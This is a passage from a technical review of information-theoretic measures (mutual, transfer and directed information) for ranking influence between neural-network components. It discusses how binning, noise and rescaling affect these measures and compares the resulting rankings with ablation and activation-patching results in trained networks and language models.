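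Yet the exact information about the input was constant at 12 bits, so both sides had been measuring something else. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call exact information quantities like this one "vacuous" in deterministic networks.

Part of the disagreement came from the scale of the bins. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations of a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. When they used the same bins throughout, all the activations of some layers fell into the lowest bin. When they fitted the bins to each layer at each stage, compression appeared in a network that had shown none. Scaling the noise to each layer in a noise-based estimator had a similar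 effect. But the results varied between networks of the same design with different initial weights, and the average over 50 of them showed neither phase clearly.

Binned estimates can break the rule that processing cannot add information. When Lorenzen and colleagues used only 30 bins to measure a ReLU network, some later layers appeared to have more information about the correct answer than earlier ones.

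Goldfeld and colleagues showed that in a deterministic network, the binned estimate of a layer's information about the input is the entropy of the layer's binned activations. This entropy is high when the inputs spread across many bins and low when they cluster in a few. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs from four equally common classes, which form four clusters. The estimate is 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, 9 bits if every input has its own bin, and zero if all the inputs share one bin.

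The information that a single tanh neuron's output carries about its input can rise and then fall during training. Goldfeld and colleagues trained such a neuron, with a little noise added to its output, to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The weight started at zero, so all four outputs coincided. As the weight grew, the outputs moved apart, and then those for −3, −1 and 1 came together again near the lower limit of tanh. If the inputs are equally common, four clearly separate outputs provide 2 bits about the input. This falls to 1.5 bits when two of them merge and to 0.81 bits when the third joins them.

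They also added noise to the small tanh network from the original study, which makes its exact information finite and dependent on the weights. The information rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered. When they used a training method that largely prevented saturation, most of the clustering and compression disappeared. Accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without that method, so the network did not need compression to perform well.

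In a larger network that classified handwritten digits, binning whole layers revealed almost nothing. Even with two bins per neuron, nearly all of the 10,000 images produced different patterns, so the estimate stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training. Clustering was still visible in single neurons and in the distances between activations. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned estimates in deterministic networks track this clustering, and that the earlier studies had observed a real change but mislabeled it.

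### Adding noise

Adding noise to the target makes its conditioned values finite. If Y is a weighted sum of independent standard normal inputs plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the conditioned value from an input with weight w is

½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

For Y = 2·X₁ + X₂ plus noise, this gives:

| Noise σ | From X₁ given X₂ (bits) | From X₂ given X₁ (bits) | Ratio | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
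| 1 | 1.161 | 0.500 | 2.32 | 0.661 |
| 0.1 | 4.324 | 3.329 | 1.30 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 7.644 | 6.644 | 1.15 | 1.000 |

The order is correct at every noise level, but the ratio of the two values depends mostly on the choice of σ, so a result such as "X₁ has 1.3 times the influence of X₂" isn't reliable. The difference is more useful because, when the noise is small, it approaches the logarithm of the ratio of the weights, here log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Adding noise also separates strong connections from negligible ones. With σ = 0.1, a weight of 0.000001 gives less than a billionth of a bit, whereas without noise it gives an infinite value. The pairwise values were already finite without noise, and adding it hardly changes them.

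The conditioned value now measures how clearly the source's variation stands out above a chosen noise level. It also depends on where the analyst adds the noise. Adding noise to every recorded activation after the network has run can create false links, as Subramanian and colleagues showed for noisy measurements. In the earlier example, X₃ had no connection to Y but a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. If all the recordings have noise of 0.1, the value from X₃ to Y conditioned on X₁ and X₂ is about 0.02 bits, because the noisy record of X₁ no longer accounts for everything X₁ and X₃ share.

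If the analyst instead adds the noise while the network is running, later neurons receive it too, and the noise can separate neurons that would otherwise be identical. In the earlier example, where A and A′ are identical and B = 3·A + C, the conditioned values from A and A′ were both zero. With independent noise of 0.1 in every neuron, the value from A is 2.12 bits and the value from A′ is still zero, so the measure now identifies the real connection. But the value from C is higher, at 3.34 bits, although C's weight is a third of A's, because A′ still accounts for most of A's variation.

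Conditioning on the source's own inputs as well removes this distortion. The injected noise is then the only part of the source that can still vary. If every neuron has the same amount of noise, the value for a direct connection in a weighted sum is

½ log₂(1 + w²)

This is 1.161 bits for a weight of 2 and 0.5 bits for a weight of 1, at any noise level. The formula is the earlier one for chains of noisy signals, with equal noise at both ends. The result has a causal meaning because the analyst made small random changes to the source and measured their effect on the target. However, it no longer measures the undisturbed network, and for a single direct connection it gives no information beyond the weight itself.

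To test how much noise a network can tolerate, Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with noise in every hidden layer to classify handwritten digits. The networks misclassified an average of 50 images both without noise and with noise of 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. With little noise, the internal activations also stayed similar to those of the ordinary network. The noise was present during training, so the results don't show how a network would react to noise added afterward.

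Less noise is better for the network but worse for estimation. For the small tanh network, Goldfeld and colleagues' theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most about 1.2 bits, but they used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer.

Bian and Bollt raise a more basic objection to adding noise. They consider functions that multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keep the fractional part. If the input is spread evenly and the output has uniform noise of width ε, the mutual information is log₂(1/ε) bits for every d. With ε = 0.01, it is 6.64 bits whether d is 2 or 100. Yet when d is 100, knowing the input to within 0.01 is useless for predicting the output, as in their earlier example.

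This is a failure only if the observer knows the source imprecisely. An observer who knows the input exactly can predict the output equally well for every d, so the noisy measure is correct to give equal values. Exact knowledge may be the more relevant case in a network, where the analyst can read the source's activation exactly.

### Rescaling a neuron

A more serious problem is that the noise level has no fixed meaning inside a network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change exactly, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

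Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2·X₁ + X₂ + 20), where the bias of 20 keeps it active for practically every input. With noise of 0.1 on its output, the conditioned values are again 4.324 and 3.329 bits. After the rescaling, the neuron computes ReLU(20·X₁ + 10·X₂ + 200), and the same noise gives 7.644 and 6.644 bits, the values that noise of 0.01 gave before. The neuron's inputs can now rank above those of every neuron that was not rescaled, although the network still computes the same function.

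When every neuron has noise, rescaling a neuron also changes the measured influence from it to later neurons. If an outgoing weight w falls from 1 to 0.1, ½ log₂(1 + w²) falls from 0.5 to 0.007 bits. The neuron then appears to receive a lot of influence but pass on almost none.

Bins of fixed width have the same problem. Geiger notes that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations. Many different sets of weights produce the same function, so the ranking depends partly on which set training happened to reach.

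The obvious solution is to scale the noise or bin width to each neuron's spread, much as Chelombiev and colleagues did for layers. With noise equal to 10% of the target's standard deviation, the two values in the example are 3.17 and 2.20 bits, and rescaling does not change them. But the 10% is still arbitrary, and every target gets the same relative precision. A target neuron whose output varies by a thousandth, with no noticeable effect on later layers, can then score as high as one that determines the network's answer.

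### Rounding

Bian and Bollt prefer rounding. For their multiplication functions, they divide both input and output into bins of width Δ. An input bin then leads to d different output bins, each equally likely, so the mutual information is

log₂(1/Δ) − log₂ d

as long as there are more than d bins. With Δ = 1/300, this is 7.23 bits for d = 2 and 4.91 bits for d = 10. The difference of 2.32 bits stays the same for any smaller bin width of this kind. The measure shows how well someone who knows the source to within Δ can predict the target to within Δ, which is the distinction that noise had missed.

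For other functions, Bian and Bollt conjecture that the value approaches

log₂(1/Δ) + h(Y) − average of log₂ |slope|

as the bins shrink. Here h(Y) is the differential entropy of the target, a version of entropy for continuous variables that can be negative. The conjecture requires the slope to be at least 1 in size everywhere. Their simulations matched it well for the multiplication functions, even when the input was not spread evenly. For sine functions, which are flat near their peaks, the formula was less accurate but still showed the right trend.

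The formula can't be exact in general, because it doesn't account for how the source and target bins line up. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target equals the source plus ½. With 300 bins per unit, each source bin maps to one target bin, and the value is 8.23 bits. With 301, each source bin maps to half of each of two neighboring target bins, and the value drops to 7.24 bits. This gap of about 1 bit between even and odd numbers of bins per unit remains however narrow the bins are, so the value never settles as the conjecture requires.

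Trained networks often violate the condition on the slope as well. An inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, a saturated tanh neuron is almost flat, and many weights are smaller than 1. Rounding also measures connection strength poorly. For Y = 2·X₁ + X₂ with Δ = 0.01, the formula gives 8.69 bits from each input when the other is known, although X₁ has twice the weight of X₂. Doubling the weight spreads the target over twice as many bins, but it also doubles the uncertainty about the target when the source is known only to within Δ. These effects cancel, except for a small difference due to the alignment of the bins, which the formula ignores.

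### Networks with few activation levels

Lorenzen and colleagues used quantized networks, in which each activation takes one of a limited number of values, so they didn't need to round the recordings afterward. They used 8 bits, which gave each neuron at most 256 levels, and rounded the activations during training before passing them to the next layer. Later neurons receive only the rounded values, so the mutual information for a given set of inputs can be computed exactly.

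They returned to the 4,096 inputs of the compression dispute and trained each type of network 50 times. The output layer showed compression in both the tanh and ReLU networks, but the only hidden layer that did was the last one in the tanh network. The original finding was therefore not purely an artefact of binning, although Saxe and colleagues were right that compression does not occur in every network. The exact mutual information in the rounded networks can change during training, unlike in an idealised network with unlimited precision.

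The method worked only for very small networks. With 32-bit activations, the layers lost almost no information. With 4 bits, the differences between layers were clearer, but the network performed worse. For handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues had to narrow one layer to two neurons to get informative values, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks reached more than 95%, but nearly every layer then had the maximum possible information, even with 8-bit activations.

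Single neurons are more promising, since an 8-bit neuron can't have more than 8 bits of entropy. But an exact value for one set of inputs may not apply to others. Two unrelated neurons, each with 256 equally common levels, have 65,536 possible combinations. On 10,000 random inputs, most of the combinations that appear will appear only once, and the exact mutual information within that set will be about 2.8 bits. The analyst would need far more inputs to estimate the true value, which is zero.

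Quantization measures the information that the network can pass on in its own number format, which is less arbitrary than a bin width chosen afterwards. Rescaling a neuron in a quantized network also changes the rounding, so it may change the network's behavior. However, two networks that give the same answers in different number formats can have different information values.

### Random projections

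For whole layers and attention heads, one can also compare one-dimensional projections. *Sliced Mutual Information* (2021) proposed averaging the mutual information over random projections of both vectors. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that projects onto k dimensions and notes that slicing greatly reduces the data and computation needed in high dimensions.

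Slicing can also make an infinite value finite. Suppose the source is a pair of independent standard normal inputs (X₁, X₂) and the target is Y = 2·X₁ + X₂. A random projection of the source usually points in a different direction from the one that determines Y, so the rest of the source acts as noise. The average over all directions is exactly 1 bit. But it is also 1 bit for Y = 1000·X₁ + X₂, or any other weights that are not both zero, because changing the weights only changes which direction determines Y.

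In high dimensions, the average becomes very small. If one attention head outputs 128 independent standard normal numbers and another copies them exactly, random projections of the two outputs are almost uncorrelated, and the sliced value is 0.006 bits. A perfect copy would score lower than a weak link between two single neurons. Sliced information measures how much typical directions in the two vectors share, so a low value doesn't mean that the vectors are weakly linked. *Curse of Slicing* (2025) calls it "a deceptive measure of statistical dependence" in its full title.

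*Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (2023) uses the largest value over all projections instead of the average, and estimates it with a neural network. This finds the strongest shared direction, but the value is usually infinite again when the target is deterministic. Slicing also doesn't help with single neurons, which have only one dimension, or when the analyst treats a finite list of inputs as the whole population. With a finite list, almost every projection still identifies the input.

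### Randomising a layer

The last approach changes the inputs to the measurement. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) adapted a measure called effective information. They set each neuron in a layer to an independent random value, drawn uniformly from the allowed range (the maximum-entropy distribution), and recorded the response of the next layer. Effective information is the mutual information between the random values and the response, after sorting both into bins.

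As with Ay and Polani's information flow, a shared input can't create a false link. For Y = 2·X₁ + X₂, with both inputs set independently to random values between 0 and 1, the pairwise values computed without bins are 1.361 bits from X₁ and 0.361 bits from X₂. An unconnected neuron such as X₃ gets zero, however strongly it correlates with X₁ on ordinary inputs. The exact value for the two inputs together is infinite, so measuring a whole layer still requires bins.

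Effective information doesn't always increase with the weight. For a single connection, Marrow and colleagues found that it peaked at a weight of about 2.72 for a sigmoid neuron, about 1.31 for a tanh neuron and 1 for a ReLU neuron. With larger weights, sigmoid and tanh neurons saturate, so most changes in the source make little difference to the output. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so the decline above 1 presumably comes from the limited range of the bins. The number of bins changed the height of the curves but not their general shape. Marrow and colleagues suggest that the largest weights in a network may not have the most causal influence.

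They also compare a whole layer with its separate connections. They define sensitivity as the sum of every connection's effective information when each source neuron is randomised on its own. Degeneracy is the part of this sum lost when all the neurons vary together, because their effects on a shared target interfere. In networks trained on flower measurements and on images of digits, effective information changed most while the error was falling fastest, and was generally flat once the network began to overfit.

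To keep the calculation manageable, Marrow and colleagues shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels, used only the digits 0 to 4 and gave the hidden layers six neurons each. Even then they needed 10 million random samples. With eight bins per neuron, a layer of six has 262,144 possible states, while a layer of 100 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Pairwise values under the same randomisation are much easier to compute, since each pair has only 64 combinations, but they don't capture influence that appears only when sources act together.

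Effective information measures what the connections can transmit when every combination of activations is equally likely. Marrow and colleagues consider this an advantage because the result doesn't depend on a particular set of inputs and might help explain how a network will respond to new ones. But it is a disadvantage for ranking influence during normal use. Two neurons that always agree on real inputs will disagree in most of the random samples, and a connection that matters only for combinations that never occur can receive a high value.

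## Do information-based rankings match the effects of interventions in trained networks?

Even a measure with finite, stable values could rank components in the wrong order. This is hard to check in a brain but fairly easy in a trained network, because anyone who has the weights can overwrite an activation, rerun the network and see what changes. Yet no published study appears to have estimated directed information between the components of a trained network and compared the values with the effects of interventions. The closest studies used other information measures, with mixed results.

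### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation measures what a network loses when a component stops responding to its input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". To score an attention head, an experimenter runs the model normally and records the margin, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The experimenter then replaces the head's output with a fixed value, recomputes the later layers, and records the margin again. The head's score is the average drop in the margin over many prompts.

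Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an experiment on two-step questions. To reach the answer to one of them, Scar, a model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. The experimenters copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simple question about the main character into the two-step question. In Qwen3-1.7B, this overturned the right answer in 10 of 11 cases, and in 9 of 11 the model then began its answer with the intermediate name. Patching 12 random neurons never overturned an answer. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin, so part of the effect was disruption rather than the transfer of a name.

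Both methods can also measure the influence of one component on another. The experimenter changes head A and records how far head B's activation moves. A single run with A changed shows the effect on every later component, so for the earlier model with 1,000 heads, 1,001 runs per text, including the unchanged one, cover all 487,500 pairs. With 10,000 tokens of text, that means processing about 10 million tokens. This is ten times as many as in the earlier recording of 1 million tokens, but the experimenter has no probabilities to estimate afterwards.

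These are total effects, which include influence that passes through other heads. To find the direct effect, the experimenter changes only what B receives from A. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls this edge patching, and it requires a separate calculation for each pair.

Researchers often use gradients to approximate the effects of ablation more efficiently. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, shows how the output would respond to a small change in each activation. The approximation can be poor for large changes, but it ranks every component with little more computation than running the model. Directed information would have to offer an advantage over this method as well as over full ablation.

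### The choice of replacement

A transformer has no neutral value that represents an absent head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several substitutes for a component's output: zero, its average activation, its activation on another input (resampling), and a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes the first two by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation.

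Directed information ignores a head's average activation, because adding a constant to all of the head's activations changes none of the probabilities in the calculation. A head that outputs the same vector for every input provides no information, yet setting it to zero could ruin the model if later layers rely on that constant. Mean ablation and resampling are therefore fairer comparisons than setting activations to zero.

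The effect of the choice of replacement values varies. In one experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components that seemed necessary for a prediction gave results within seven percentage points of each other with zero, mean and resampled replacements. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampling. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the same group of components in GPT-2 Small ranked first out of 24 in a test of factual recall, whether the replacements were zeros, means or activations from other inputs. The top of a ranking may therefore depend less on the replacement values than the size of the effects does.

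Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose varying the strength of the intervention. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute. On their scale, +1 is a neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation for the other statement in the pair, and 0 is halfway between. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on this scale for different prompts, so they remove an uncontrolled amount of the signal. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, setting one or two neurons to −1 on this scale reduced the preference for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%.

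### Components that compensate

Ablating a component can make it look unimportant because other components compensate. In the example with Mary and John, three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the correct name. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

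Gong and colleagues therefore measure each remaining head's effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows after the removal. This ranking separates the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model reaches 0.665.

They also prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. Directed information from either one to any later component would then be the same, because it depends only on the recorded activations. It is therefore impossible to tell from a recording of normal operation which of the two would matter after a failure.

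Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensation usually comes from a dormant component becoming active. They weakened the main neurons' signal in steps and measured 81 later units. Of these, 52 supported the correct verdict more, or opposed it less, roughly in proportion to the signal removed. The researchers call these units counterweights because they already oppose the main neurons in the intact model, and ablation only reduces that opposition. Another 16 units passed the signal on. Seven heads in the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied also behaved as counterweights.

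Measures based on recordings can find counterweights more easily than dormant backups, because counterweights already respond to the main neurons. But directed information has no sign, so a counterweight and a relay that respond equally clearly to the same neuron receive the same value, even though the counterweight cancels the neuron's effect on the output and the relay carries it.

### Several valid causal rankings

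A head's effect also depends on which other heads are active. Instead of ablating heads one by one, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and fits all the gates together, keeping the model's weights fixed, to make the correct text as probable as possible. Starting from that solution, it fits the gates twice more, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. The paper classes a head as facilitating the task if its gate stays near 1 despite pressure towards 0, as interfering if its gate goes to 0 despite pressure towards 1, and as irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both times.

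The method adds only one number per head, and fitting these numbers takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Nam and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads had almost no effect. Heads that activation patching had singled out also had higher facilitation scores than the rest.

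But the results varied between fits. In the model with 1 billion parameters, 72.1% of heads facilitated a set of syntax tasks in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.2% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. Different groups of heads can evidently suffice for the same task, so a ranking that gives each head one fixed number cannot match them all.

Interventions can also give different results because they test different things. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings about a head: removing it does damage, a simple classifier can read the task from its activation, restoring its activation repairs the damage, and moving its activation to another prompt transfers the computation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats when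 the task was to add or subtract clock times, compared with at most 0.486 nats for other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the source prompt required the same computation as the target. The head had moved some broad feature of the prompt rather than the operation, though the first result alone could have been mistaken for a transfer of addition. None of the heads in about eight combinations of model and task passed all four tests. This doesn't rule out transferable heads elsewhere, since Quirke confirmed only in limited settings that the method could detect a transfer.

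*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified single-block network, the success of patching and the damage from ablation are generally unrelated, and that neither limits the other. A test of whether an information measure predicts the effect of intervention therefore has to specify which intervention it means.

### Information flow and pruning

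Venkatesh and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an information measure and interventions. They trained small networks on biased data and tested whether removing the connections with the most information about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, reduced bias the most. They also tested whether removing the connections with the most information about the correct answer reduced accuracy the most.

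They start from the flow measure described earlier, a neuron's largest conditional mutual information with the message. For a connection, they multiply this by the absolute value of its weight, a step they describe as heuristic. They estimate the information with a support vector machine, a type of classifier, trained to predict the message from the activations. If the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the classifier is right with probability a on new data, the activations provide at least

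1 − H(a) bits

where H is the two-way entropy from the noisy copy. An accuracy of 90% therefore gives at least 0.531 bits. The conditional values are differences between two such estimates. The difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, and it can be negative, in which case Venkatesh and colleagues set it to zero.

They used three datasets:

- The synthetic data had three features, two of them strongly affected by the protected attribute. The network had one hidden layer of three neurons.
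- The census data covered 10,600 people, and the task was to predict whether their income was above $50,000. Venkatesh and colleagues selected the people so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. One network again had three hidden neurons, and a larger one had two layers of three.
- The third set contained images of the digits 4, 5, 8 and 9. The network had to separate 4 and 9 from 5 and 8, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. It had five hidden layers of six neurons.

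The experiment used 100 networks of each type, trained from different initial weights, and measured how the output changed when each connection was removed on its own. The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the drop in accuracy or bias after its removal. A positive value means that removing connections with more flow tended to cause a larger drop.

| Network | Layer of connections | Accuracy | Bias |
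|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| | 2 (last) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Census, smaller network | 1 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| | 2 (last) | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Census, larger network | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | 3 (last) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Digits (connections from the input left out) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| | 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| | 3 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| | 4 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| | 5 (last) | −0.03 | −0.12 |

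The best result, 0.77, means flow accounts for 59% of the variation in the effect. In the last layer, the relation is weak everywhere. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest this is because the two output neurons provide the same information, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. This redundancy would hide the effect of a single intervention, much as it does with backup heads.

The digit network's results are the most worrying for anyone hoping to apply the method to a large model. Its correlations are close to zero, and one is clearly in the wrong direction. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, since removing one connection from a larger network seldom changes much. But they also switched to a faster, correlation-based estimator for this network. That estimator gave erratic results on the synthetic data, where the relationships are nonlinear, so it may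 partly explain the poor correlations.

The successful cases may also have a simpler explanation. The measure includes the connection's weight, and removing a connection with a tiny weight has little effect. The reported results do not include a comparison with ranking by weight alone, so it is unclear how much the information improves the ranking.

Pruning several parts together gave more encouraging results. Venkatesh and colleagues ranked neurons, connections or whole paths by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, then gradually shrank the weights of the highest-ranked ones. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. Pruning by the opposite ratio increased bias. In the smaller census network, random pruning gave a trade-off between bias and accuracy that fell between those of the two rankings. The measure is therefore somewhat useful for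 choosing a group of parts to prune, even where it poorly predicts the effect of pruning a single connection.

All of this concerns information about a message and its effect on the output. Directed information between two components is a different quantity, so good results for one would not guarantee good results for the other.

### High scores without effects

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) provides an earlier counterexample. The researchers ranked neurons by measures such as mutual information with the correct class, then removed them in that order. Mutual information was a fair guide to which neurons supported good classification. But in a network trained on handwritten digits, second-layer neurons had more information than first-layer neurons and were so redundant that removing many of them made no difference.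 In that layer, removing neurons in order of rank had much the same effect as removing them at random.

Other scores based on observation have failed in similar ways. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews and rejects the once-common assumption that the words an attention head focuses on must matter to the model's decision. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention about equally, but removing one had roughly five times the effect of removing any other head in the model, while removing the other had little effect.

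*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoder features in language models, points to a different cause of mismatch between scores and intervention effects. In 213 of the 548 cases where removing a feature had a noticeable effect, the feature never fired at the final token, the position from which the score was calculated. Directed information over token positions would avoid this particular mistake because it takes the source's earlier activations into account.

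### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested an information-based ranking on much larger networks. They gave language models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to stories, and recorded the norm of each attention head's output over 100 generated tokens. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded expert modules instead of heads.

They then took the heads in pairs. For heads A and B, the starting point is the information that their current values jointly provide about their next values:

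I( A_t, B_t ; A_(t+1), B_(t+1) )

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues apply the four-part partial information decomposition to both the current and the next values, which gives 16 combinations. They use two of these, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. For each head, they average both quantities over time, prompts and the other heads it is paired with. They then rank the heads by each average and subtract one rank from the other. By this measure, heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mainly redundant. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

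This ranking does not use directed information or a closely related measure. With one-step windows, the transfer entropy from A to B consists of four other combinations, in which information begins as synergy or as unique to A and ends as redundancy or as unique to B. Synergy that remains synergy is information that the next values of A and B reveal only together, so it does not measure how much A helps to predict B. Two heads can also share such information because both respond to the same sampled tokens.

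To test the ranking, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with five random orders. They measured the change in behaviour as the relative entropy between the original and ablated models' next-token predictions. Both models received the text the original had written, so that early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, ablating heads in order of synergy changed the predictions more than ablating them in random order.

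In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, and separately to redundant and random sets, then measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant heads. In a third test, they used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with five runs for each choice of heads. Accuracy after training the synergistic half was about 1.4 standard deviations higher than after training a random half, and about 5 standard deviations higher than after training the redundant half. With supervised training, they found no significant difference.

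These results show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random set is spread over all of them, so the middle layers might just be more sensitive to damage. Random sets that match the synergistic set's number of heads in each layer would separate the two explanations. The comparison with redundant heads has the same problem, because those come mainly from the early and late layers. The tests also don't show whether synergy ranks individual heads correctly within the core.

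*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) presents the core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration. It is not independent confirmation, because Rosas is an author of both studies and the paper reports no new experiment on attention heads. It does clarify that the ranking reflects only synergy between pairs of heads, so it misses information that three or more heads provide only together.

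The two papers also describe different ways to calculate redundancy. Riedl and Rosas take the smaller of the two sources' total information about the target. The formula given by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues takes the smaller value for each outcome of the target, then averages these values. Synergy is calculated by subtraction, so the choice of redundancy formula could change the ranking. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers have proposed many definitions, some based on incompatible requirements, and that none is best for every purpose.

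### Transfer entropy as a training aid

Transfer entropy has a longer history in network training, where it has been used as a tool rather than as a prediction to test. Moldovan and colleagues describe earlier work by Herzog and colleagues on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Herzog's group thresholded the activations, estimated the transfer entropy between directly or indirectly connected neurons, and averaged it by layer and by class of image. The values were generally lower between distant layers than between neighbouring ones. The group used the averages to set up feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones.

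*Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* describes a three-stage procedure intended to improve classification. Herzog and colleagues trained the network in the usual way, fine-tuned it with the feedback connections, and then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find the version that performed best.

Better classification doesn't show that transfer entropy ranked the connections by influence. The network adapts to the feedback, and the genetic algorithm selects for performance whatever the reason, so feedback could help even if its strengths were in the wrong order. Shuffling the transfer entropy values among the connections would show whether their order matters, and removing connections from a trained network in order of transfer entropy would test whether the ranking matches their influence. Neither the convolutional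 work nor the faster training method of Moldovan and colleagues was designed to test this.

### What a decisive test would need

A transformer with a few hundred attention heads would be large enough for a meaningful test. The experimenters would record the heads on one set of texts, estimate directed information for each pair of heads, then use a second set of texts to measure the effects of interventions. Using separate texts would prevent a measure from doing well merely because it fits peculiarities of the recording.

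Directed information and the intervention effect have to measure the same kind of influence. Pairwise directed information includes influence through intermediaries, so it should be compared with the total effect of head A on head B, while conditioned directed information should be compared with the direct effect from edge patching. If the experimenters reduce B's output to its norm for one measurement, they should do the same for the other. They would also have to replace A's activations at every token position, because directed information covers the whole sequence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) describes an intervention of this kind, in which the researchers replaced one neuron's activations at all time steps with those from another recording.

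Estimating directed information would be the harder half of the experiment. Bai argues that for tokens, a language model's ordinary training already provides much of what the estimate needs, because the model learns to predict each token from a window of earlier ones. Nobody has trained a comparable predictor for the activations of one head given the past of another, so the experimenters would have to build it. They would also have to fix the bin width or noise level in advance and repeat the estimates with other settings. A simple check would be to rescale some ReLU neurons, as in the earlier example. This doesn't change the network's output, so it shouldn't change the ranking either.

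One ablation per head is not enough to measure the effects of interventions. Experimenters should use several replacement values and several strengths, and remove some heads together to expose backups. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) combines two methods, selecting heads both by how much of an effect disappeared when they were ablated and by how much returned when they were patched. Sets of 1 to 12 heads accounted for 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect in Pythia-410M. If two careful intervention methods agree only moderately on the order of the heads, we should not expect directed information to agree better with either.

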